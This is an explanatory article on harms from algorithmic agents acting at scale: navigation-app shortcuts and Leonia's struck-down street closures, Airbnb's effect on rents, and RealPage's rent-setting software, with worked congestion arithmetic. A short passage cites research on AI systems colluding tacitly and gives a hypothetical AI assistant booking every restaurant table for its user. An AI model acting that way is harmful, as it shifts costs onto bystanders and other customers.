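# How communities and regulators push back against the mass behavior of algorithmic agents

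## What mass algorithmic behavior is, and who can be held to account

Mass algorithmic behavior occurs when software steers the same kind of decision for very many people at once. A navigation app, for example, picks routes for thousands of drivers on the same highway, and if a side street is faster, many of them turn onto it together. The people who live there get a traffic jam, even though no driver has done anything wrong and the app has worked as its makers intended. Since the 2010s, towns, cities and regulators have tried to limit such harms with road closures, registration schemes and bans on certain software.

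An *algorithmic agent* is software that chooses an action on someone's behalf, or that recommends one and largely determines what the person does. Drivers can ignore a suggested turn, but once enough of them follow it, the effect on the street is much the same as if they had no choice. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) puts the number of monthly Google Maps users at over two billion.

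Calling software an agent does not make it accountable. An article in Nautilus on the study of machine behavior compares software to a dog whose owner has to answer for it when it bites a bystander. With a route planner, it is harder to say who the owner is.

*Aggregate behavior* is the combined effect of many such choices. It may be harmful even when each choice is reasonable and lawful. Usually the people choosing share something with limited capacity, like a road or a city's stock of flats. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues) gives an example from an Italian mountain area in October 2024, where travelers followed Google Maps' advice to get around a highway queue and ended up in jams that ran through the villages. The villagers bore an *external cost*, a cost that falls on people who had no part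 in the choice that caused it.

### Telling aggregate harm from faults and conspiracies

*Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn* (Kast and Oldani, November 2026) reports on a man in the Detroit area who could not get the apps to stop. This looks like a product fault, because even one car on a lawn is wrong, and correcting the map would presumably end the problem without making anyone worse off. Heavy traffic on a side street can't be fixed that way, because the street is a real public road and the app's estimate of the travel time may be perfectly accurate. The first car through does no noticeable harm, but the thousandth does. A rough test is therefore to imagine the software with a single user: if the harm is still there, the product is at fault.

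A conspiracy involves an agreement, but algorithmic agents can cause harm together without one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, describes collusion as generally secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. It treats this separately from social dilemmas, in which each party follows its own interest and everyone together does worse. One example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One person doing this is a nuisance, but a few thousand would leave the restaurants fully booked and half empty, even though they had never agreed to anything.

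Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they do not. Hammond and colleagues point out that this distinction may not hold for AI systems, and that it is hard to ascribe intent to the simpler ones. Landlords who each give their figures to the same pricing program are close to the line between the two, because the software does the coordinating and they never need to speak to one another.

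### The three main cases

Navigation apps such as Waze and Google Maps compare travel times and send each driver along a quick route. Residents along the shortcut get *cut-through traffic*, meaning vehicles that neither start nor end their trip in the neighborhood. Leonia, New Jersey, is a town of 1.6 square miles near the George Washington Bridge. BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* reports that, according to the mayor, rush hour used to bring in about 4,000 cars and a tie-up at the bridge now brought 12,000. One resident sometimes needed ten or fifteen minutes to get out of her driveway. The town eventually closed 60 side streets to outsiders at peak hours. Waze replied, correctly, that the spread of congestion over public roads was a problem long before GPS apps, which is one reason why proving that the apps caused the traffic takes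 some work.

Short-term rental platforms such as Airbnb list homes by the night, rank them in search results and suggest prices to hosts. Guests get an alternative to a hotel, hosts can often earn more than a long-term tenant would pay, and the platform takes a fee. Neighbors live with the noise and turnover, and people looking for a lease find fewer apartments. The software determines less here than a route planner does, since the owner decides whether to list. But it makes renting to strangers so easy that thousands of owners do it. In response, New York's Local Law 18 requires hosts to register with the city.

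Rent-setting software recommends to landlords how much to charge for an apartment. The Markup's *Landlords Are Using AI To Raise Rents* describes how RealPage, the leading American supplier, has historically pooled its clients' private data on applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy in an area, and used the data to make recommendations to all the participating landlords there. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that landlords and RealPage gain from higher rents at tenants' expense. RealPage said its software was legally compliant and blamed high rents on a housing shortage.

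Some of these harms, such as noise and blocked driveways, deprive people of sleep and time that nobody else gains. A higher rent instead moves money from the tenant to the landlord, and economists are often reluctant to count a price change alone as a loss to society. On that view, a city that wants to intervene over rents needs a further argument, such as that competition has broken down or that the people losing money are those least able to afford it. The authorities made both arguments in the RealPage case.

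### A worked example: a highway and a side street

Suppose a thousand cars make the same trip every morning and can take either a highway or a side street. The highway takes 10 + *n*/100 minutes with *n* cars on it, and the street takes 14 + *n*/50. So the street is slower when empty, and each extra car slows it down twice as much as it would the highway.

Without an app, only the residents think of using the street. All thousand cars take the highway, and each trip takes 10 + 1000/100 = 20 minutes.

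Now some drivers get an app. The first one to turn off saves almost six minutes. Once a hundred have done so, the street takes 16 minutes and the highway 19, so app users save four minutes and everyone else saves one. Drivers keep turning off until 200 cars are on the street and both routes take 18 minutes (14 + 200/50 for the street, 10 + 800/100 for the highway). Nobody can then save time by switching, which traffic theorists call a Wardrop equilibrium. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes the same sequence in a simulation model. Most cars in the model stay on the freeway when there are no apps, and as app use grows they move to roads with traffic lights and stop signs that weren't designed for so much traffic.

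Every driver in the example has saved two minutes. (That is partly because the example is so simple. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, proved that drivers who learn of an extra route cannot lose by it in a network like this one. They also proved that in more tangled networks, which include most real ones, there are travel times for which those drivers end up slower than before.)

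Are 200 cars on the street the right number? For the drivers as a whole, it is too few. Take one more car off the highway and put it on the street. Its own trip still takes about 18 minutes. On the highway, though, it was adding a hundredth of a minute to each of 800 trips, or 8 minutes in all, and on the street it adds a fiftieth of a minute to each of 200 trips, or 4 minutes. The other drivers gain 4 minutes between them. With *m* cars on the street, the total driving time is

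(1000 − *m*)(20 − *m*/100) + *m*(14 + *m*/50) = 20,000 − 16*m* + 0.03*m*²

and this is lowest at *m* = 16/0.06, or about 267 cars. The total is then roughly 17,870 minutes, against 18,000 with the app. But the 267 drivers on the street need 19.3 minutes while those on the highway need 17.3, so each of them would rather go back, and an app that looks for the fastest route for each driver will not produce this split. Engineers call the split with 200 cars *user-optimal* and the one with 267 *system-optimal*. The distinction survives a change of goal. University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance* points out that Google Maps' fuel-saving mode minimizes each driver's own emissions, which is a different thing from minimizing everybody's.

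The arithmetic so far leaves out the people who live on the street. They are worse off with the app's 200 cars than with none, and worse off still with the 267 that would be best for drivers as a whole. Suppose each passing car harms the residents, taken together, as much as losing *c* minutes harms a driver. The best number of cars on the street is then (16 − *c*)/0.06. If *c* is 4, the best number is exactly 200, and the app's number is right only by luck. If *c* is 10, the best number is 100, and the app's 200 cars are no improvement on the situation before the app, because drivers save 2,000 minutes and residents lose the equivalent of 2,000. If *c* is 16 or more, the best number is zero. Much of the dispute over shortcuts is about the size of *c*, and the people who argue for a low value rarely live on the street.

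Google has tried a mild version of system-optimal routing on real roads. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month test in ten US cities, in which Google Maps steered trips away from about 100 congested road segments per city on some days but not others. The change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by around 2% on the targeted segments and 0.35% across all the roads affected, including those that took in the extra cars. In Atlanta, traffic moved off the central highway and onto many roads around the edge of the region, each of which took a little more. The results cover speed, travel time and fuel, but not the effects on people living along the roads that took the extra traffic, which were probably small at this scale.

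There is also evidence that apps often push drivers toward big roads instead. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, varying the share of cars that followed a commercial service's routes from none to all. When all cars followed the service, they covered up to 14% fewer distinct road segments than with no app. They also moved onto highways and main arteries, whose share of emissions in Florence rose from about 18% to 36%. These results count against treating diversion onto side streets as the typical outcome. However, the simulation used the services' routes for typical traffic, to exclude accidents and roadworks, and did not include Waze. It therefore leaves out days like Leonia's worst mornings, when the bridge was backed up.

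### The four parties, and who answers for the harm

The *user* is the person the software acts for. A *firm* is a business that uses the software to earn money. The *platform* is the company that builds or runs the software and serves many users or firms. A *bystander* is someone outside the transaction who is affected by it or by the countermeasure.

| Case | User | Firm | Platform | Bystander |
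|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | Driver | Ride-hailing company | Waze, Google Maps | Residents of the street |
| Short-term rentals | Guest, occasional host | Commercial host with many flats | Airbnb | Neighbors, people looking for a lease |
| Rent-setting | None | Landlord | RealPage | Tenants |

Tenants don't fit neatly in the last column, because they sign a lease with the landlord. But they have no part in the arrangement between the landlord and the software company, which is where the recommended rent comes from.

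Courts can act most easily when one party has broken a rule and another can show the damage, but aggregate harm often involves neither. Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis from Sweden's National Board of Trade, calls this a blind spot in the EU's rules for AI. Those rules focus on illegal content, individual harm and clear causes, while the effects of lawful systems build up slowly across a whole population and are hard to tie to one actor. Ordinary liability law has a similar gap. Hammond and colleagues explain that it often requires that somebody failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an AI agent intended the harm or should have expected it, possibly nobody is liable.

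Victims have their own reasons for not going to court, and *Beyond the individual* (2021), by the KU Leuven legal scholar Smuha, lists three. People may not know that software is behind the harm, or may be unable to prove it. Each person's share of the harm may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge. And people may accept the practice because they benefit from it, which weakens the position of anyone who objects on their behalf. Losing fifteen minutes in a driveway, for example, is maddening but not worth a lawsuit. Tenants have more money at stake, but they see only the rent, not the program that suggested it.

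A town that wants to act usually has to write a rule, and the rule has to name somebody. The *legal target* is the party that must follow the rule and can be punished for breaking it. *Incidence* is who ends up bearing the cost. Suppose a city charges a booking platform $10 for every stay. The platform is the legal target, but if it adds $6 to the guest's bill and takes $3 out of the host's payout, it bears only $1 itself. The split depends mostly on who has good alternatives. If guests have plenty of hotels to choose from, the platform can't pass as much as $6 on to them, and if hosts have no better use for their flats, it can take more than $3 from their payout. In the textbook case, the split would be the same even if the city charged the guest instead.

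The burden can also fall on people who had no part in the transaction. When Leonia closed its streets, a lawyer who sued the town argued that the traffic was going to neighboring towns instead.

Responses to different kinds of software follow much the same steps. The town or regulator has to show that the software causes the harm, rather than something else such as a housing shortage or a bridge. It has to decide whom to regulate and find a measure it can enforce, such as closing a street, making a platform check a host's registration before taking a booking, or banning certain data from a pricing program. Afterwards, somebody has to check who ended up bearing the burden. Choosing whom to regulate is easier when one company owns a fleet of vehicles, because that company answers for every car. AI agents that act for millions of separate people are likely to make every step harder.

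## Showing that the software causes the harm

According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), drivers had been cutting through Leonia for decades to avoid the queue for the George Washington Bridge, but the police chief blamed Waze and similar apps for the recent influx. Both can be true, so the town needed to know how many of the cars would have come without the apps, which nobody can observe directly.

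The mayor's figures don't show that the apps caused the increase, because the 4,000 cars came in an ordinary rush hour before the apps and the 12,000 came on a bad morning at the bridge with the apps in use. A fairer comparison would be between a tie-up from before the apps and an equally bad one from 2017.

### Choosing a comparison

A town can at least start by measuring how much of its traffic is passing through. In Morgan Hill, a Californian city on US Highway 101, residents and city staff believed that drivers were using local roads to avoid freeway jams. *Morgan Hill Roadway Regional Cut-Through Analysis* (Zhou, Jain and Del Rio, 2023) used location data from phones and vehicles to identify trips that neither began nor ended in the city. About 41% of the morning-peak traffic heading from south of the city to north of it used city streets rather than the freeway. Most of the drivers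 on city streets had come in from the south on other roads, and few had turned off the freeway, but 72% joined the freeway on their way out. Through traffic made up less than 5% of the cars on some road segments and more than 50% on others, and its share peaked when the freeway was most congested.

That timing supports the residents' belief about the freeway. It is weak evidence that apps are responsible, because a commuter who has driven the route for twenty years also avoids the freeway when it is full. The same consultants did a similar study in 2019, but the apps were already in wide use by then, so it can't serve as a baseline.

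Even with a true "before" count, traffic can change over the years for other reasons. Suppose a side street carried 400 cars in the morning peak before the apps and carries 700 now. Over the same period, a similar street nearby that offers no shortcut went from 400 to 500 because the region grew. The apps then seem to account for 200 of the side street's 300 extra cars. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*.

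This comparison has a serious weakness for traffic, because the apps may have changed the second street too. Suppose regional growth alone would have taken both streets to 550 cars, and the apps then moved 50 cars from the second street and 100 from the highway onto the first. The counts would still be 700 and 500, but the true effect would be 150 cars, not 200.

Comparing places with and without the software works best when it reaches them at different times. *Do ride-hailing services worsen freeway congestion and air quality?* (Krishnamurthy and Ngo) used Uber's staggered entry into California's counties between 2009 and 2015, and found less weekday freeway congestion in the average county the company entered. Navigation apps reached every town with a phone signal at about the same time, so there is no county without them to compare with. Google can create its own comparison, as it did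 in its 2026 routing trial by switching whole cities between two sets of rules on alternate days. Towns and most independent researchers can't do that, so they use simulations instead.

### Simulated traffic with and without apps

In 2018 it was still unclear how the apps affected traffic as a whole. Researchers at Berkeley had found that apps put stress on side streets, and Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) reported that their work also suggested heavy use might raise the *price of anarchy*. This is the total travel time when every driver takes their own fastest route, divided by the lowest possible total. In the example of the highway and the side street, it is 18,000/17,870, or about 1.007, so selfish routing adds less than 1% to those drivers' total travel time.

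Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane (2022), in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems*, simulated a full day of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 19 million trips on a million road segments. They varied the share of trips that could change route from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. A car with the app checked for a better route at most every five minutes, and the driver always switched if the new route would cut travel time by more than two minutes and more than 20%.

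Total delay fell as adoption rose, though the gains tailed off after about 70%. At full adoption only 2% of trips changed route, because most never met a serious jam, and the rerouted trips saved 16 minutes on average. The rerouted cars moved from highways and main roads to neighborhood streets. About 7,000 km of local roads took extra traffic in the morning peak. Three-quarters of that length got fewer than six additional cars, but 110 km of local road became newly congested. The change is a clear improvement for the region as a whole, though not for people living along those 110 km.

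The Italian simulation of Florence, Milan and Rome seems to contradict this, since Cornacchia and colleagues found that apps gathered cars onto fewer roads. But that happened only above an adoption rate of between 25% and 50%, depending on the city and the service. Below that rate, cars used very slightly more of the road network than with no app. The concentration was much weaker in Milan (4% to 7% fewer road segments at full adoption) than in Florence or Rome.

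Why do the two disagree? Partly because the Italian cars followed advice for typical traffic, while the Californian cars reacted to jams as they formed. But a lot depends on what the drivers *without* an app do, and here the two teams made nearly opposite assumptions. In the Bay Area simulation these drivers all take the route that would be fastest on empty roads, and they stay on it however bad the jam gets. The highways clog, and the app can hardly avoid spreading the cars out. In the Italian simulation the computer multiplies the travel time of each road by a random number between 1 and 5 before a driver without the app picks a route. Two neighbors with the same commute may therefore go quite different ways, and the app brings them together. (Upper limits of 3 and 7 gave consistent results, but even 3 scatters drivers a good deal.)

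Before the apps, real drivers were not that stubborn or that random. They listened to traffic reports on the radio, and some knew they could cut through Leonia. So the Bay Area figures probably overstate how much traffic the apps add to side streets, and the Italian figures probably overstate how much the apps concentrate traffic.

Both teams did find that the effect depends on how many drivers use the app, and so did Bagabaldo, Gan and colleagues (2024) in *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics*. In their simulation, traffic flowed best when 30% to 60% of drivers followed live routing. They also modeled congestion as an infection that spreads from road to road, and it spread least, relative to how fast it cleared, at 40%. The Italian results for CO2 vary more. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most at 20% adoption and raised them by 9% at full adoption. In Milan, Google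 Maps still cut them by around a fifth at full adoption. A town can't work out a safe level of app use from these results, but because the effect changes with adoption, a study from when few drivers had the app may be a poor guide to what happens now.

*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, found that drivers who followed the app saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. Among drivers whose route the app changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The study has a better baseline than the others because its drivers without the app follow routes that Google had recorded from people's phones. Some of those people were surely using an app already, so the true saving could be larger.

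The savings, however, are averages over the drivers who followed the app. Cornacchia and colleagues kept everybody else on their old routes and did not report whether those drivers gained or lost time, or how much traffic the side streets took. They simulated one day in December 2020, when the pandemic had thinned the traffic, and left out trips of more than 20 minutes. They also point out that outsiders cannot replicate the study. These limits don't make the 6.5% wrong, but it doesn't measure harm to anyone, so a navigation company that cites it in a dispute with a town has not addressed whether its app causes harm.

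Road layout is a rival explanation for some of the concentration. In *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) used only the road maps of 56 cities to count how many distinct routes of nearly equal length connect two points. They found fewer near highways and ring roads. In Rome the number dropped sharply 10 to 12 km from the center, where the main ring road runs. The layout of a city like Rome would concentrate traffic to some degree even if no one used a navigation app.

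### How much listings add to rents

Airbnb's short-term rentals grow fastest in neighborhoods that are becoming fashionable, where rents would rise anyway. Comparing listings with rents would therefore attribute rent increases to Airbnb that were due to the neighborhood's growing popularity.

In *The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents*, Barron, Kung and Proserpio (2021) tried to separate the effect of Airbnb listings from that of local fashion. They combined worldwide Google searches for "Airbnb", which no single neighborhood can influence, with how touristy each American zip code already was in 2010. When interest in Airbnb rises everywhere, listings rise more in touristy places, and they used only that part of the growth to estimate the effect on rents. The method fails if touristy places were becoming more desirable for some other reason in the same years. As a check, they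 looked at zip codes that never had any listings, where the same combination did not predict higher prices.

"The Effect of Home-Sharing on House Prices and Rents" found that a 1% increase in Airbnb listings raises rents by 0.018% and house prices by 0.026% in a typical zip code. Listings grew by much more than 1%, though. If they double, rents rise by about 1.2%, or $25 a month on a $2,000 apartment. If they grow tenfold, as they did in places that started with very few, the same formula gives about 4%, though it may not be reliable for such a large increase. The effect was weaker where more owners live in their own homes, which makes sense because an owner who lets out a spare room doesn't remove a home from the rental market.

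Airbnb's effect on rents can vary widely within a city. *Do Short-Term Rental Platforms Affect Housing Markets?* (Garcia-López, Jofre-Monseny and colleagues, 2020) used a similar design within Barcelona and estimated that Airbnb had raised rents by 1.9% in a neighborhood with average Airbnb activity and by 7% in the tenth of neighborhoods with the most. A city-wide figure would understate the increase for people who live near the cathedral, while the figure for the busiest neighborhoods would overstate it for everyone else.

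The usual objection, that the housing shortage raises rents far more than Airbnb does, seems right. Barron, Kung and Proserpio attribute only about a fifth of the yearly increase in American rents to Airbnb. But the shortage is also why listings affect rents as much as they do. If builders could quickly replace every apartment that turned into a hotel room, listings would barely move rents at all. So a city can accept that the shortage is the bigger problem and still have a reason to regulate listings, as long as it doesn't promise tenants that the rules will make the city affordable.

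### Separating better pricing from coordination

The best-known estimate, from the White House Council of Economic Advisers, is that rent-setting software costs renters an average of $70 a month in buildings that use it. News reports often present this as the cost to renters in general. PYMNTS's *Santa Monica Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools Amid Housing Crisis* (2025) gives the figure for the Los Angeles area as $34. It adds that, according to the council, tenants of landlords who don't use the software can pay more too, because rents around them have risen.

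Higher rents in those buildings would not prove that landlords are coordinating. A program that tracks the market well will raise rents faster in a boom than a manager with a spreadsheet, so a study that covers only boom years would show landlords with the software charging more even if they were all competing hard. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2024) tried to separate better pricing from coordination by identifying by hand which management companies had adopted such software and matching this with data on apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, a period that includes the financial crisis. Buildings with the software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times, as better pricing should. But where more of the market used the software, rents were higher overall.

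Their test for coordination is whether rents are set to maximize each landlord's own profit or the combined profit of all the landlords using the software. For example, a landlord with 100 apartments, each earning $500 a month above its costs, considers raising the rent by $20 and expects five tenants to leave. The other 95 would pay $1,900 more, but the five empty apartments would lose $2,500, so a landlord acting alone would not raise the rent. If two of the five would move to other buildings that use the same software and earn the same margin, the group would lose only three tenants, or $1,500, and the increase would be profitable.

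Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between buildings, then calculated what rents would be if the software's users sought joint profits and if each landlord sought only its own. The actual rents fit joint profit-seeking better. The resulting markup was estimated at about $25 per apartment per month.

Some of the gap between the council's estimate of $70 a month and Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 may be due to timing, since the academic data end in 2019 and the council's estimate describes 2023. The council also assumed that users of the software coordinate, so its figure holds only if they do, whereas Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination before estimating its cost. Their result still depends on having the right model of how tenants choose. It also doesn't show how the landlords came to price as a group, and separate programs that learn to keep prices high without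 sharing any data might produce the same pattern. The lower estimate is safer for a regulator to quote, and it still amounts to $300 a year for each household.

### Where the evidence usually goes wrong

In traffic disputes, people often blame the app for demand that was already there. *Cut-Through Traffic Mitigation Research* (Ackermann, Solomon and Schiesel, 2020) reviews how nine American municipalities dealt with shortcuts, and several of the programs are older than the apps. Chevy Chase, Maryland, set its restrictions after a traffic study in 2002, and two of the three programs in Fairfax County, Virginia, date from the 1990s. In Fremont, California, locals had long known Mission Boulevard as a way around the freeway, although heavy through traffic came only with the apps. The underlying cause was that too many jobs were in Silicon Valley and too many of the homes were on the far side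 of Fremont, and getting rid of Waze would change neither. The apps can still make an old shortcut busier, because they suggest it to strangers when perhaps only a few hundred regulars knew it before.

Towns also tend to rely on complaints instead of traffic counts. In the places Ackermann and colleagues reviewed, staff judgment and input from residents identified problem streets more often than traffic data did. Complaints are useful because they show how much people mind the traffic, which sensors can't measure. But they come from people with the time and confidence to complain. West Palm Beach, Florida, found that its first traffic-calming program, which had elaborate procedures, succeeded only in richer neighborhoods that already had community organizations. Fairfax County guards against this by requiring both 150 trips in each direction and the support of 75% of the neighbors before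 it will restrict a street.

Percentages can also be misleading. In Morgan Hill, through traffic made up more than half of the morning cars on one stretch of Main Avenue, but that stretch carried fewer than 500 cars in the peak hour. Through traffic made up only about a third of the 1,500 to 2,000 cars on part of Butterfield Boulevard, but that was probably more through cars than on Main Avenue.

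Some figures come from people with a stake in the answer. Google employees wrote the Salt Lake City study. The White House published its $70 estimate in December 2024, four months after the same administration's Justice Department sued RealPage. Leonia's police chief told WNYC that there were fewer cars in town after the announcement of the closures, before the police had fined anyone, but this was the impression of an official defending an unpopular rule. Such figures are still worth using, because the interested party is often the only one with good data. Google knows how many drivers it sent down a street on a given morning, while the town can only count the cars that came.

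## Restricting drivers with closed streets, turn bans and fines

A town that believes outsiders are using its streets as a shortcut has few ways to compel the company whose app sent them there. It does control its own signs and police, so most towns start with a rule for drivers. Such a rule is easier to enforce because drivers have to be in town to cause the harm, and an officer can stop them there. The app's routes stay the same unless the company chooses to account for the new rule.

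### Leonia closes its side streets

Leonia went further than most towns. The council adopted its first closure ordinance in December 2017, and in January it added a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Starting January 22, 2018, about 60 side streets were open only to residents and people with a destination in Leonia from 6 to 10 in the morning and 4 to 9 in the evening, every day of the week. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and CBS News reported that the borough had given out 4,000. The main roads stayed open to everyone.

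Leonia's 18 police officers could not have checked every car. According to ABC7 New York's *New Jersey town closes streets to non-residents during rush hour*, the police chief said that more than 2,000 vehicles often came through from just one of the three nearby interstate exits. An officer who stopped a car without a tag also had to find out where it was going, and could not easily disprove a driver's claim to be visiting a bakery in Leonia. But in WTKR's *New Jersey town wants residential streets removed from GPS apps* (2018), the mayor, Judah Zeigler, said the main reason for the law was to get Waze, Google Maps and others "to remove our side streets from their algorithms". ABC7 New York reported that the apps had stopped routing drivers onto those streets by the first day of the closures.

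It is unclear whether anyone ever paid the $200 fine. ABC7 New York's *New Jersey town begins issuing $200 tickets to non-local drivers* (2018) reported that police began writing tickets on February 5, when a two-week grace period ended. But two weeks later Zeigler told a meeting in neighboring Englewood that police had issued no summonses, according to Olohan's *Controversial move to ban bridge traffic draws rebuke*. Zeigler repeated this to ABC7 New York in the spring, and in August the borough's lawyer told News 12 that Leonia had never enforced the ordinance. By then officials had a reason to play down enforcement, because the state had called the closures illegal, but their accounts agree. The February report probably gives only the date when police could start writing tickets. Even so, one woman told the Englewood meeting that Leonia police had stopped and questioned her three times.

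### Why the ordinances were void

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who lived in nearby Edgewater and drove through Leonia every workday, sued the borough on January 30, 2018. According to Courthouse News, she claimed the town had no right to deny her access to public streets. In March, the state's attorney general wrote to Leonia that the closures were invalid. Olohan's *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'* quotes the letter, which relied on an earlier official opinion that towns have no inherent power to restrict the public's free use of streets.

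Zeigler answered that a 1977 US Supreme Court decision let towns restrict the roads under their control. Olohan notes in *Street fight moves back to court room* that the decision was about commuters who parked in residential areas. It is a weak precedent for closing a street, since a driver who can't park there can still drive through.

Rosa asked for an immediate halt to the closures and lost in May, so the signs stayed up. The state's Department of Transportation joined the suit in June and won on August 30. The written opinion, Bariso (2018), in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, rests on a New Jersey law that requires a town to get the state transportation commissioner's approval for any traffic ordinance that places "any impact" on a state road. Under state regulations, a restriction on a local street has an impact if it applies at a junction with a state highway or within 500 feet of one,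 or if it causes a queue that reaches that far. Leonia's list included every street that meets the eastern side of Grand Avenue, which is State Route 93, and the commissioner had approved none of it. The ordinances were therefore void, whether or not they had delayed traffic on Grand Avenue. The judge did not settle Rosa's larger question of whether a town may keep outsiders off its streets.

Leonia asked the judge to reconsider. Its lawyers wanted time to gather evidence on whether the closures affected Grand Avenue, but the definition made that irrelevant. They also asked him to strike out only the streets next to Grand Avenue. Bariso refused because he thought too few streets would remain to reduce traffic in the town, and because the state has to review such an ordinance as a whole. The first reason is debatable, since Leonia had by then separately listed about 32 streets away from Grand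 Avenue, though some of them may lie within the 500 feet. Bariso also said that no state law lets a town create "no through" streets at all, which would have invalidated a shorter list too.

The borough also wanted to keep the closures in place while it applied for approval. A court allows that only if, among other things, the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and more harm than the delay would cause others. Bariso found that the borough met neither condition, because residents only had to leave for work or school "a few minutes earlier" and had lived with the traffic for years. He found that the many drivers who crossed Leonia each day, and those on Grand Avenue, would suffer more if the closures continued.

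The judge gave no figures for either side, and delay was the only harm to residents that he considered. Borough officials had spoken publicly about accidents, including a death at an intersection on a day of long bridge delays. But the only harm Leonia's lawyers claimed in their motion was the need for time to correct their procedure, so he had little else to weigh. He also treated heavy through traffic as the status quo, although the borough's complaint was that the apps had caused it. A town with accident records and before-and-after traffic counts might do better on these points, but it would still need the commissioner's approval.

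### The replacement ordinances

Leonia had already passed new ordinances on September 17, 2018. One closed the 32 or so streets away from Grand Avenue, which the borough thought it could do without approval. Another closed about 23 streets next to Grand Avenue, and Leonia sent that one to the commissioner. On October 12 Bariso told the borough to cover its signs and stop enforcing the closures. Olohan's *Englewood 'In Limbo' as Leonia Street Fight Continues* reports that Leonia then had the suit moved to a federal court, and the attorney general asked for it to be sent back. In December the council gave the mayor a separate power to close streets for up to 48 hours at a time.

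The commissioner rejected the replacements on their wording alone, reasoning that towns can't create no-through streets. The Superior Court of New Jersey's appeals decision *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020) held that state law required her to study the documents Leonia had sent and judge whether the closures served safety and the flow of traffic. The judges had her reconsider the ordinances. She rejected them again in October 2020, and in April 2022 the Superior Court upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

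This time much of the argument was about evidence. The commissioner found that the state's traffic counts did not show that Leonia's rush-hour traffic came from drivers who left the highways and cut through to the bridge. Leonia cited its police chief's account and three years of counts, but it relied heavily on a 1998 study, done long before Waze, and had not supplied the engineer's certification the law requires. The commissioner also expected the closures to create new traffic problems and hazards.

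Her finding on through traffic undercuts the borough's whole case, but it is hard to know how reliable that finding is. The court's opinion gives no dates for the state's counts, which would be weaker evidence if the apps were still routing drivers around Leonia at the time.

The Borough of Leonia's published code still contains the restriction and the $200 penalty, but neither has any force because the commissioner rejected the ordinances.

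### Shops and neighbors

Zeigler told WNYC (*New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'*, 2018) that far fewer cars were backing up on the town's streets. Just as many cars could still have been passing through Leonia, because Zeigler said in Englewood that the aim was only to push traffic onto the main roads.

Leonia had marked the closed streets with modified "Do Not Enter" signs, and customers from other towns stayed away from its restaurants and shops. One restaurant manager told WNYC that diners could choose plenty of other towns. In Fox 5 New York's *Leonia's nonresident vehicle ban hurts shops*, a florist said her regulars didn't want to risk a ticket. The ban allowed anyone with a destination in Leonia to drive in, including these customers, but that is hard to explain on a sign drivers read in two seconds. On February 15 the merchants marched to Borough Hall.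 Zeigler called their evidence of lost revenue anecdotal, but admitted that the signs were a "big mistake" and promised plainer ones.

News 12's *Leonia road restrictions impact neighboring Englewood drivers* reported that a resident could no longer turn right out of Ridgeland Terrace, an Englewood street along the Leonia border. According to Olohan's *Concerns over Leonia road closures*, the resident wrote to her city manager that her trips took twice as long and that traffic had grown on Broad Avenue, Fort Lee Road, Grand Avenue and Jones Road.

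Zeigler replied later that 16 of the 19 people who had spoken against the closures in Englewood lived on one block. This suggests the trouble was not widespread, though it hardly helps the people on that block. Sklar's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* recounts that Fort Lee, which lies between Leonia and the bridge, had warned that the closures might push congestion its way. A month into the closures, Zeigler said that Fort Lee seemed happy with less traffic. Neither Fort Lee's warning nor Zeigler's statement came with a traffic count.

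### How much of the harm moves

The example of the highway and the side street can put rough numbers on displacement. With the app, 800 cars took the highway and 200 took the side street, and every trip lasted 18 minutes. Suppose the town now closes its street, and the apps start to offer a street in the next town that they had ignored until then. With *n* cars on it, this street takes 15 + *n*/50 minutes, a minute more than the closed one did. Drivers turn onto it until it is no faster than the highway:

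15 + *n*/50 = 10 + (1000 − *n*)/100

This gives *n* = 500/3, or about 167 cars, and a trip of 18 minutes and 20 seconds, which is 20 seconds longer for each driver. The first town has 200 fewer cars and the second has 167 more, so only 33 have gone back to the highway.

In the earlier calculation, *c* was the number of driver minutes as bad as the harm one passing car does to residents. Taking the 33 cars off side streets spares residents harm equal to 33*c* driver minutes, but the thousand drivers lose 333 minutes in total. The closure helps people overall only if *c* is above 10.

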